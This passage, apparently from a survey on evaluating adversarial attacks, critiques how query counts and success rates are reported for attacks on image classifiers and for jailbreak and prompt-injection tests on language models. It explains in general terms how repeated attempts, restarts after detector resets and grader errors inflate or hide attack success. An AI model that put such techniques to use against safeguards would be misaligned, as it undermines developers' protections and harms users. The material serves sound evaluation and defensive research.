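| 5 | 0.05 | 34.5% | 3,500 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 7,000 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 11,200 |
| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 15,400 |

The rise in attack success from 0% to 75.5% combines a different attack, 21 restarts and a larger perturbation limit. The new attack's first run accounts for 21 percentage points, and restarts at the original limit of ε = 0.05 add 18. The other 36.5 points came after the researchers raised ε. The fairest comparison with the original claim is therefore 39.0%, or 21.0% for a single run. Either figure shows that the defense doesn't stop all query-based attacks at the original limit.

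A similar problem affects their results for QPA, another of the three defenses. Square Attack succeeded on 1.0% of images with an ℓ2 limit of either 0.5 or 1.0, but on 32.5% with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to the norm, but the ℓ∞ test also allowed far larger changes. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by 0.05 gives a total change with an ℓ2 length of about 19.

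Blocked queries should count towards the query total, because the attacker sent them and may have paid for them. In the first run against AdvQDet, the defense flagged about 41% of the queries, or roughly 284 of every 700. Leaving these out would reduce the reported total from 700 to 416. For a strengthened version of Square Attack, AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of the queries, and the attack fooled the model on 14.0% of the images in one run. Without the flagged queries, that run would seem to have used two queries per image.

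A paper also has to state what happens after a query is flagged. In these tests, each run continued until it used up its budget, but a real service might close the account at the first alarm. AdvQDet's designers say that it detects an attack within about three queries, so that policy would end most runs almost immediately. The ordinary Square Attack fooled the model on 4.5% of images, always on the first query, when the defense had no earlier query to compare it with. Ali and colleagues regard these successes as a limitation of the classifier, and reporting them separately keeps them from counting against the detector.

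A report that counts the successes from restarts should also count their queries. One run on all 200 images used up to 140,000 queries and fooled the model on 42 images, or about 3,300 queries per success. Later runs skipped images that the attack had already solved, so ten runs at ε = 0.05 used roughly 960,000 to 1,040,000 queries for 78 successes, or between 12,000 and 13,500 per success. Successes after the first run took about 23,000 to 25,000 queries each. These figures assume that every run used all 700 queries per image.

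The single-run result poorly predicts the effect of restarts. If every image had a 21% chance of being solved in each run, ten runs would have solved 1 − 0.79¹⁰ = 91% of them. They actually solved 39%, so the images differed greatly in difficulty, and most were not solved in any run at that limit.

Restarts may also require time or new accounts, because they help most when the defense has cleared its record of past queries. QPA clears its record every 24 hours and detects Square Attack after about 18 queries. Its designers estimated from this that an attacker would need 333 days on average. If each restart had to wait for a daily reset, 22 runs would take about three weeks. Results tables for such a defense should therefore list the number of runs and resets beside the queries.

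False alarms also matter, because a defense that flagged every query would stop all attacks but be useless. Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on photographs of traffic signs, many of which look alike. It raised false alarms for 91% of the images of 30 km/h speed-limit signs at one setting and 32% at a less sensitive one. AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the prediction for an earlier image, so a false alarm can give an honest user the wrong label. These errors lower the model's clean accuracy. Tests that send each image only once, with no earlier queries on record, would miss them.

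## How far do one attack's numbers move from paper to paper?

Bandits-TD, the full version of Bandits, is a popular baseline, so several groups have measured it under nearly the same conditions. The table shows their results for untargeted attacks on Inception v3 under the ℓ∞ norm, with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Two of the groups also tested NES. In the last column, each failed run counts as 10,000 queries.

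| Attack | Measured by | Images | Success rate | Success-only mean | Failure-charged mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits-TD | Ilyas and colleagues | 10,000 | 95.4% | 1,117 | 1,526 |
| Bandits-TD | *Parsimonious* | 10,000 | 94.9% | 1,030 | 1,487 |
| Bandits-TD | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 1,000 | 96.6% | 957 | 1,264 |
| NES | Ilyas and colleagues | 10,000 | 77.8% | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| NES | *Parsimonious* | 10,000 | 80.3% | 1,660 | 3,303 |

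The mean query count for Bandits-TD over successful runs falls by 14% from the first paper to the third, although the attack's design had not changed. For comparison, *Parsimonious* reports that its new attack used 30% fewer queries than Bandits-TD in its tests.

### What the papers disclose

The groups attacked different images and, in at least two cases, different copies of the model. *Parsimonious* used the trained Inception v3 that comes with TensorFlow, while Andriushchenko and colleagues used PyTorch's. Two trained copies of the same network can have different weights, and so different adversarial examples.

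The attack's settings are a less likely cause. The *Parsimonious* team asked the Bandits team for up-to-date settings, but the values listed in *Parsimonious* seem to match the original ones. Four of the five are identical. The fifth, the tile size, is 6 pixels in the original paper and 50 in the later one, but both probably describe the same tiles, since dividing a 299-pixel-wide image into a 50 by 50 grid gives tiles about 6 pixels wide.

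Andriushchenko and colleagues also corrected the image-selection error in the Bandits code. The next table compares the published results with the corrected ones on three models. The corrected runs also used a new image sample, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the correction. The VGG networks may differ too, because only the later paper specifies the version with batch normalization.

| Model | Failure rate | Success-only mean | Failure-charged mean |
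|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 4.6% → 3.4% | 1,117 → 957 | 1,526 → 1,264 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.4% → 1.4% | 722 → 727 | 1,037 → 857 |
| VGG-16 | 8.4% → 2.0% | 370 → 394 | 1,179 → 586 |

On VGG-16, the mean query count over successful runs rose by 6% from one paper to the other, while the mean that also includes failed runs fell by half. A reader who checked only the first mean would have thought the two papers roughly agreed.

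### What remains unexplained

Between the first two papers, the success rate of NES rose by 2.5 percentage points while that of Bandits-TD fell by 0.5. An easier model or set of images would normally have raised both. The papers also list matching settings for NES, and *Parsimonious* used the NES code that Ilyas and colleagues had released.

A fourth measurement is harder to reconcile with the others. Li and colleagues ran Bandits-TD with the same norm and ε but a budget of 2,000 queries. It solved 59.9% of the images, with a mean of 592 queries. If the attack solves 96.6% within 10,000 queries, as Andriushchenko and colleagues found, the other 36.7% must take more than 2,000 queries each. The success-only mean would then be at least

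(0.599 × 592 + 0.367 × 2,000) / 0.966 ≈ 1,127,

but Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 957. The *Parsimonious* result fails the same test, with a minimum of 1,111 and a measured mean of 1,030. The original mean of 1,117 passes only if nearly every late success came just after query 2,000. Bandits-TD therefore seems to have performed worse for Li and colleagues than for the other groups, although they used the released code with its default settings. Their NES results pass the test easily.

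The discrepancy could change how Li and colleagues' own attack, PPBA, ranks against Bandits-TD. PPBA solved 67.9% of the images. If the early successes in Andriushchenko and colleagues' run of Bandits-TD also averaged 592 queries, that run solved at least 72% of its images within 2,000 queries. Nobody ran PPBA in that setup, so it isn't clear which attack would have done better there.

### How much could be chance?

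Even a perfect repetition of an experiment gives a different success rate if it uses new images. For a success rate p measured on n randomly chosen images, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

on either side. At 85% on 1,000 images, this is ±2.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues' success rate of 84% on Google's Cloud Vision service comes from only 50 images, so the interval is about ±10 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. To reach ±2 points, they would have needed about 25 times as many, at a cost of roughly $1,100 if each failed run used 2,000 queries.

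The formula doesn't work close to 0% or 100%. If an attack never fails on 1,000 images, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. A common rule of thumb for the upper limit is 3/n, where n is the number of images.

By this standard, the 0.5-point change in Bandits-TD's success rate could easily be due to chance. The 2.5-point change for NES is about four times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

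Mean query counts are noisier than success rates because a few slow runs account for much of the total. One image can change the number of successes by at most one, but it can add anything from one to 10,000 queries to the sum. The papers don't report the standard deviation of the counts, but their other figures give bounds on it. Andriushchenko and colleagues' test of Bandits-TD had a mean of 957 and a median of 218, so the slower half of the successes averaged at least 1,478 queries more than the faster half. The standard deviation is therefore at least 739, and it can't exceed about 2,940, the value if every successful run took either one query or 10,000.

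With 966 successes, the mean query count has a 95% margin of error somewhere between ±47 and ±186 queries, or 5% to 19% of the mean. The margin for the success rate in the same experiment is only about ±1 percentage point.

The first two papers used ten times as many images, so chance is a weaker explanation for the difference between their means of 1,117 and 1,030 queries. The 87-query gap would fall within the 95% interval only if the standard deviation were close to its largest possible value.

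### What changes with the random seed?

In the experiment described earlier, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack ten times in each of four settings, using 1,000 images per setting. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs.

| Model | Norm and ε | Outcome | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 0.0% ± 0.0% failures | 72 ± 2 | 11 ± 1 |
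| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 0.6% ± 0.1% failures | 638 ± 12 | 163 ± 8 |
| Robust digit classifier | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 87.0% ± 0.1% robust accuracy | 299 ± 47 | 52 ± 7 |
| Robust digit classifier | ℓ2, 2 | 16.0% ± 1.4% robust accuracy | 1,454 ± 71 | 742 ± 78 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that the results are stable because these variations are much smaller than Square Attack's lead over its rivals. This is reasonable for ResNet-50, where the mean varies by 2 to 3%.

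In the third row, the mean varies by 16%. The small number of successes probably contributes to this, along with the randomness of the starting point. At 87% robust accuracy, at most about 130 of the 1,000 images count toward the mean, and an average over 130 runs is nearly three times as noisy as one over 1,000 runs with the same spread.

The median isn't always the steadier statistic. In the last row, it varies by 11% and the mean by 5%.

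Repeating an attack with different seeds also doesn't measure the uncertainty from the choice of images. For the ℓ2 attack on ResNet-50, the gap between the mean and the median implies a standard error of at least 15 queries, and possibly as high as 77, when both the seed and the images change. The table's figure of 12 therefore understates how much the mean might differ in another group's experiment.

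### Comparing attacks on the same images

Much of this noise arises because some images are harder to attack than others. If two attacks run on the same images, subtracting one query count from the other for each image removes the difficulty that both attacks share.

In the ten-input example, the failure-charged means are 6,100 queries for attack A and 3,075 for attack B, a difference of 3,025. If the attacks had run on separate samples of ten images, the standard error of this difference would be about 1,980. The difference would then be only 1.5 standard errors, too small to show which attack is better. Because both attacks ran on the same ten images, we can compute the standard error from the per-image differences instead. This gives about 1,170, so the difference is 2.6 standard errors, although ten images are still too few for a firm conclusion.

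Pairing also narrows the interval for a difference in success rates. Suppose two attacks solve 85% and 88% of the same 1,000 images. Treating the results as separate samples gives the 3-point difference an interval of about ±3 points. But if 40 of the images were solved only by the better attack and 10 only by the other, pairing the results shrinks the interval to about ±1.4 points.

In a targeted test, pairing also requires the same target classes, since some wrong labels are much harder to reach than others. *Parsimonious* gave every attack the same target for each image.

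Bootstrap intervals are useful for statistics that have no simple error formula, such as medians or queries per success. The experimenter draws 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 in the results file, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values gives an approximate interval. Each draw should keep an image's results for all attacks and seeds together so that the comparison stays paired. The method needs no new queries, but it does need the query count and success flag for every image, which a published table of averages doesn't provide.

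### Copied baselines and borrowed curves

A paper that copies another paper's figures can't make a paired comparison. Andriushchenko and colleagues reran Bandits but copied the untargeted results for Parsimonious from its own paper. Their table therefore compares 957 queries for Bandits, measured on 1,000 images with PyTorch's model, with 722 for Parsimonious, measured on 10,000 images with TensorFlow's. Parsimonious appears to need 25% fewer queries than Bandits in that table. The difference was 30% when the same researchers ran both attacks.

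The *Parsimonious* paper does this better by printing copied and rerun results in separate rows. Its own attack's advantage would have been 35% if measured against the copied figure for Bandits.

Copied figures can also change between papers. For targeted ℓ∞ attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues took most of the competing results from *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*. Their table lists a mean of 25,341 queries for Bandits and 7,184 for Parsimonious, while the *Parsimonious* paper lists 26,421 and 7,485.

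They ran SignHunter, one of the competitors in that table, themselves, but on only 100 images, so its 1.1% failure rate must come from a single failed run. The 95% interval for that rate reaches about 6%, so the table is not enough to establish that SignHunter's failure rate is below Bandits' 7.5% by anything like the printed margin.

Rerunning a baseline can be unfair too, if its settings don't suit the new test. Ilyas and colleagues tuned Bandits for Inception v3 and used the same settings on ResNet-50 and VGG16. *Parsimonious* retuned Bandits when lowering ε to 0.01, and changed three of the five settings. It also found that results varied more with the settings for Bandits than for its own attack, which has only one.

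Success-versus-queries curves have the same problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues' own curves come from 1,000 images, and the borrowed ones from 500 or 10,000. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval is ±4.4 points for 500 images, ±3.1 for 1,000 and ±1.0 for 10,000. Square Attack's lead of about 20 points over BayesAttack is too large to be sampling error, but the borrowed curves for BayesAttack and DFOd-Diagonal-CMA are too close together to rank them. Every point on a curve comes from the same images, so an easy sample raises the whole curve, and a smooth curve doesn't make the comparison more certain.

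*TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) compared, under common conditions, attacks that prepare an altered image on several local models and then query the target to improve it. Across 17 settings, the queries brought little or no benefit, contrary to earlier papers' claims.

### From a local model to a cloud service

Most published query counts come from models on the researchers' own computers. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, which they revised for a 2025 workshop, argue that such tests make attacks look cheaper than they would be against a cloud service. They name three common mistakes:

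- **Skipping image encoding.** A cloud service typically receives a compressed JPEG file, and compression can erase part of the attacker's change. In most experiments, the attack changes the model's raw input instead.
- **Changing the image after resizing.** This assumes that the attacker knows the model's input size. It also leaves fewer pixels to search, because the original photograph is usually larger.
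- **Sending impossible pixel values.** The Bandits code doesn't keep values between 0 and 255. A local model accepts such an input without an error, but a cloud service would reject it.

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues built their own image-classification service, DeepAPI, which accepts encoded images and resizes them itself. They tested SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 queries.

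Square Attack had a lower success rate and needed more queries against the service than against a local model. Bandits also had a much lower success rate against the service. Wu and colleagues explain that resizing ignores some original pixels, so changing them doesn't affect the scores or help the attack choose a direction. They plot both gaps but don't give their sizes as numbers, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular correction to published figures.

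SimBA did about equally well in both settings, but this is weak evidence that encoding and resizing don't affect it, because it succeeded on only about 5% of images either way, which left little room for a drop. The attack may have been poorly tuned. In Li and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests with the same ε, the version called SimBA-DCT solved 64.2% of images on Inception v3 within 2,000 queries, with a mean of 747. Given that mean, at least a quarter of the successes took fewer than 1,000 queries, which amounts to at least 16% of all images.

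The second practice, changing the resized image, is a fair way to compare two search methods on the same classifier. It is misleading when a paper presents its query count as the number of queries needed to attack a commercial service.

Query counts also don't show how long an attack on a cloud service would take. Wu and colleagues say that a cloud service usually responds in 0.5 to 2 seconds, while a local model can answer more than 100 queries per second. Sent one at a time, 10,000 queries would take between 1.4 and 5.6 hours on the cloud service, compared with under two minutes on the local model. An attacker can save time by working on many images at once, without changing the attack. Sending many queries at once for a single image is harder because most attacks use each answer to choose the next query.

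Li and colleagues' 84% success rate on Google's service shows that attacks on a real service can work. But they allowed a larger change there than in their local tests (16/255, or about 0.063, instead of 0.05) and counted an attack as successful when the three original top labels disappeared. The difference between their local and cloud results therefore doesn't measure how much harder the real service was to attack.

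## How are repeated attempts against language models reported?

A language model answers in text, so testing one requires a different definition of success. In a jailbreak test, the attacker succeeds if the model complies with a request it should refuse. In a prompt-injection test, the attacker plants an instruction in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page, and succeeds if the model follows it. A person or program, called the grader or judge, decides whether each response counts as a success.

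Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a forbidden answer the next. An attacker can therefore repeat the request, and the success rate depends heavily on how many tries are allowed.

An attempt is one try at a request, ending in a response or a series of actions that the grader can judge. It uses one query if the attacker sends a single message, and several if the attempt is a conversation. Success within k attempts is the share of requests on which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds. If each attempt is a single query, this is the success rate at a budget of k queries. Queries per success is again the total number of queries, including those from failed attempts, divided by the number of successes.

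Papers usually report an "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this name is misleading, because the figure is normally the share of the attacker's goals that were met, not the share of attacks that worked. Allowing more attempts per goal raises this figure, even if no single attempt is more likely to work.

### Estimating success within k attempts

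Suppose an experimenter makes n independent attempts at one request, and c of them succeed. To estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, we can imagine drawing k of the n recorded attempts at random. There are C(n, k) ways to choose them, and C(n−c, k) of those ways include no success. Therefore

estimated success within k attempts = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

For 20 attempts with 2 successes and k = 10, this gives 1 − 43,758/184,756, or 76%. A simpler method uses the observed success rate of 10% and gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

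The simpler method gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, so the true chance of success within ten attempts is 65%. An experiment with 20 attempts will produce two successes on average, but it will produce none about 12% of the time, and sometimes four or five. Averaged over all these results, the first formula gives the correct 65%, while the simpler one gives 57%, because one success too few lowers the simpler estimate by more than one success too many raises it.

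The first formula needs at least k recorded attempts and treats them as interchangeable. It doesn't suit an attacker who learns from each refusal, because later attempts then differ from earlier ones. For such an attacker, the experimenter has to run multiple sequences of k attempts and count how many include a success.

### Why the single-attempt rate isn't enough

With several requests, the experimenter should apply the formula to each request and then average the results. Pooling all the attempts first gives a different answer, because the success rate varies between requests. The table shows three invented sets of requests, each with an average single-attempt success rate of 1%.

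| Chance of success per attempt | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% on a tenth of requests, 0% on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% on one request in a hundred, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first and last rows are the two extremes. If attempts are independent and the average single-attempt success rate is p, the success rate within k attempts can be anywhere from p to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

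Queries per success differ even more. If the attacker sends up to 100 single-query attempts per request and stops at the first success, the first set takes 100 queries per success and the third takes about 9,900.

The single-attempt success rate can also rank models by safety in the wrong order. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding against one model, whatever the request, while attempts against another model always succeed on 2% of requests and never on the rest. The first model looks safer after one attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on 63% of requests against it and still 2% against the second.

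Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful requests. They collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. The single-response success rate was about 20% under most settings, but success within 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More randomness reduced the chance of success per response on many requests, but on others it raised that chance from almost zero to slightly above zero, which was often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

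Published results for commercial models also suggest large differences between requests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Anthropic's model failed 4.7% of the time against a single strong attack, 33.6% against ten and 63% against 100, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. If every attempt in every case had the same 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The difference between 63% and 99% means that the model resists some attacks almost every time, or that later attempts add little to earlier ones.

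The number of attempts also affects how useful a defense appears. If a defense halves the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 1% on every request, the success rate for 100 attempts falls only from 87% to 63%.

### False successes add up

The grader's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Suppose a model never gives a forbidden answer, but the grader has an independent 1% chance of wrongly marking each response as a success. The reported success rate is then 1% after one attempt, 10% after ten and 63% after 100. These rates are the same as those in the first row of the table above, although every success here is false.

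Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the reported success rate can depend on the grader. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times, without changing the wording, and graded the responses in several ways. A request counted as a success if at least one of its 100 responses passed.

| Grader | Requests with a success in 100 responses |
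|---|---|
| Keyword check (no listed refusal phrase in the response) | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model scoring how specific and convincing the response is | 50% |
| Informal review by a researcher | about 42% |

When the model answered each request only once, all three automated graders gave a success rate of 0%. Some of the later successes were incoherent text that merely contained words from the request. But the informal review found apparent successes on about 21 of the 50 requests, so grading errors probably don't explain the whole increase. Nguyen and colleagues note that the reviewer's judgments were subjective, and that they didn't validate the automated graders for this test.

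The choice of grader can also reverse a ranking. In the main experiment, one family of attacks had the highest average success rate of eight under the keyword check (96.0%) and the lowest under the language-model grader (2.7%). On one target model, 31 of the 50 responses selected for this attack only repeated the request in English, without refusing or answering it.

Equal overall accuracy doesn't make a grader fair to two models. For a single attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

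reported rate = (share of true successes the grader catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate. In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Yet the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%. For the second model, these figures imply that the grader catches 90% of successes but also passes 30% of failures.

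An experimenter can reduce false successes by having people check every response the grader passed, or by confirming successes with a second grader. If two graders each wrongly pass 1% of responses and their errors are unrelated, both wrongly pass the same response 0.01% of the time. After 100 attempts per request, about 1% of requests would then have a false success. But graders often make similar mistakes, so the real improvement may be much smaller. Repeating the request, as in the retests for randomized classifiers, doesn't help if the grader wrongly passes the same kind of answer every time.

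### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Using different numbers of attempts violates the first condition, and grader errors violate the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, in which Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) had 31%. The 89% comes from selecting the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. If every response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the 58-point gap doesn't show which attack is more effective. They suggest a closer comparison that would also give GCG 392 tries, taken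 from the 500 versions of each prompt that it produces during its search.

A fair comparison between a jailbreak and no attack also needs equal numbers of attempts. A large earlier study made about 50 attempts per request with each of 17 jailbreak methods but tried each unaltered request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unaltered requests 50 times against Llama 2 7B, with highly random word choice, and recorded a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had a success rate of 88% on that model, and many others were below 60%. The five-point difference isn't reliable because the two experiments used different graders, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent benefit could come from the extra attempts.

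Some of that study's requests also weren't clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in its political activities category, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be acceptable. Including acceptable requests inflates the success rate, much as including images that a classifier already gets wrong does.

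Nguyen and colleagues show that changing the number of attempts can reverse a comparison between attacks. On the model Vicuna, an attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while one called rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. This limit also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting successes against the number of attempts.

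### How JailbreakBench counts queries

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 100 forbidden requests with a public leaderboard. It reports the success rate and the number of queries per success. PAIR, one of the attacks tested, runs 30 searches on each request for up to three rounds, so it sends the target at most 90 queries per request.

The first two columns of figures below come from their results. The other two are calculated from those, assuming for the last column that PAIR used all 90 queries on every request where it failed.

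| Target model | Success rate | Queries per success | Mean queries over all requests | Mean queries over successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 60.0 | 49.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 2,205 | 88.2 | 45.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 60.4 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 120.6 | 60.3 | 30.6 |

Queries per success must include the queries used in failed runs. PAIR's four successful runs on Llama-2 used at most 360 of the 8,820 total queries, and failed runs used the rest. If failed runs were left out, GPT-4 would appear to be the easiest of the four models to attack, even though PAIR failed on half of the requests. Llama-2 would appear only slightly harder to attack than Vicuna, though it actually took 37 times as many queries per success.

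A successful run can also be reported by the number of queries up to its first success or by the total number it used. In an example record from the benchmark, the fifth query succeeded but the run used 30, probably because PAIR's searches run side by side. The total is the better measure of the run's query use.

The same column lists much larger numbers for GCG, 442,000 queries per success on Vicuna and 12.8 million on Llama-2. GCG runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 candidates per request. Dividing 256,000 by its success rates of 58% and 2% reproduces both figures. GCG uses the model's internal gradients, so these candidates aren't queries that a black-box attacker could send. GCG's tests on GPT models reuse prompts prepared on other models, and the benchmark leaves the query column blank for these tests.

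*JailbreakBench*'s queries per success is easy to confuse with the average in *Graph of Attacks* (2025). The latter is described as the queries "required to achieve successful jailbreaks", but its formula divides by all goals, including those where the attack failed. By that formula, PAIR on Llama-2 would average 88 queries instead of 2,205. *Graph of Attacks* also counts GCG's steps and treats them as comparable with queries. With the settings in *JailbreakBench*, counting steps instead of candidates would divide GCG's total by 512.

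Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as their grader partly because it gives few false positives. They compared six graders with the majority vote of three experts on 100 pairs of prompts and responses. Llama Guard marked 7% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 47% of the successful ones, while a simple rule-based grader marked 23% of the failed attacks as successes.

A grader's error rate depends on the kind of response, so a 7% rate does not necessarily invalidate the results of an attack with 90 tries. PAIR failed on 96 of the Llama-2 requests, after about 8,640 queries in total. If Llama Guard also guided the search, as in the paper's example settings, it classified none of those responses as jailbreaks, so its false-positive rate on that model's ordinary refusals must be far below 7%. Experimenters should therefore measure grader errors on the responses that the attack actually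 produces.

### Competitions and system cards

Gray Swan also runs public competitions to make AI systems misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that targeted AI agents, models that can act through software tools. Participants competed for money to make agents break their rules, sometimes over several messages, and the organizers added successful approaches to open benchmarks and live leaderboards.

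The share of competition entries that succeed doesn't measure the success rate of a typical attempt, because participants choose their targets, learn from earlier failures and stop when they like. The entries therefore mix beginners' first tries with experts' final versions. Running one fixed set of attacks on every model gives a more even comparison, although those attacks can't adapt to each model.

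A later Gray Swan competition covers indirect prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction reaches the agent through outside material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it tests for harm that can't be undone, such as leaking private data or making unintended payments. It ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Attackers may improve from one round to the next, so results should be reported with the round the attacks came from.

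Developers publish some of these results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. TechFeed reports that it has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and that it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results for an attacker with 15 attempts:

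| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The success rate for a single attempt was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, these rates correspond to about two and six successes. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, even though both models faced the same attacks.

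The success rate depends as much on the attacker as on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports another result from the Opus 4.8 card, in which Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, Shade, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment. That is 14 times the 0.5% for the fixed attacks on the same model, also with a single attempt. With extra safeguards, Shade's success rate was 2.09%.

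The setting can affect the reported success rate even more. VentureBeat describes an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A developer who quoted only the coding result would make the model seem much more resistant to attack.

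A report of zero successes should also give the number of trials. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as about 3/129, or 2.3%. This limit applies only to the attackers and number of attempts in the test.

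### Attempts until the first unsafe answer

A request that gets no forbidden answer in k attempts is a censored run, because the first forbidden answer might come on a later attempt or never. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applies survival analysis to this problem. It defines the time to unsafe sampling, T, as the number of responses a model generates for a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one.

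When each response has the same independent chance p of being unsafe, the number of responses T needed to get an unsafe one averages 1/p. But the first unsafe response often comes much sooner. If p is 0.1%, the average is 1,000 responses, yet there is a 10% chance of an unsafe one within the first 106. Davidov and colleagues therefore predict a lower bound on T for each prompt, which T should meet or exceed for 90% of new prompts.

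The method first trains a model to predict quantiles of T from the text of the prompt. These predictions can be wrong, so it uses a separate set of prompts to correct them. Checking a predicted bound of 200 can take 200 responses for one prompt, which is too many to generate for every prompt, so the method selects some prompts at random and tests each up to its predicted value. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times in the estimated error rate, to stand in for similar prompts that weren't tested. The method then adjusts the predictions until the estimated error rate is no more than 10%.

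This correction doesn't require successive responses to be independent, so the definition also covers an attacker who changes the prompt after each failure. But the experimenter has to fix the maximum number of responses before seeing any of them. Giving extra attempts to prompts that seem close to an unsafe answer would invalidate the guarantee, for the same reason that it biases a Kaplan–Meier estimate.

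Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 sentence beginnings from a collection made for measuring toxic language. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, completed the sentences, producing about 30 million responses, and an automatic classifier labeled the toxic ones. The predicted bounds were too cautious without the correction. Once it was applied, close to 90% of the test prompts reached their bounds at every sampling budget tried, and larger budgets gave higher, more informative bounds.

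The 90% guarantee applies to prompts as a whole. If a developer picks only the prompts with the highest predicted bounds, more than 10% of them may produce an unsafe answer before the bound is reached. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts resemble the old ones. It covers only answers that the classifier labels toxic, so the classifier's errors affect the result.

Some recent work reports a censored cost in money instead of attempts. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models with several hundred thousand prompts. An attack counted as successful if it was reusable and worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber security. Finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers found no such attack and reported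 the cost as more than $14,000.

That last figure is a lower bound, as with any censored run. It also depends on the attacker, and FAR.AI's main figures assume a low-effort one. For some models, involving an expert increased the number of reusable attacks found about tenfold.
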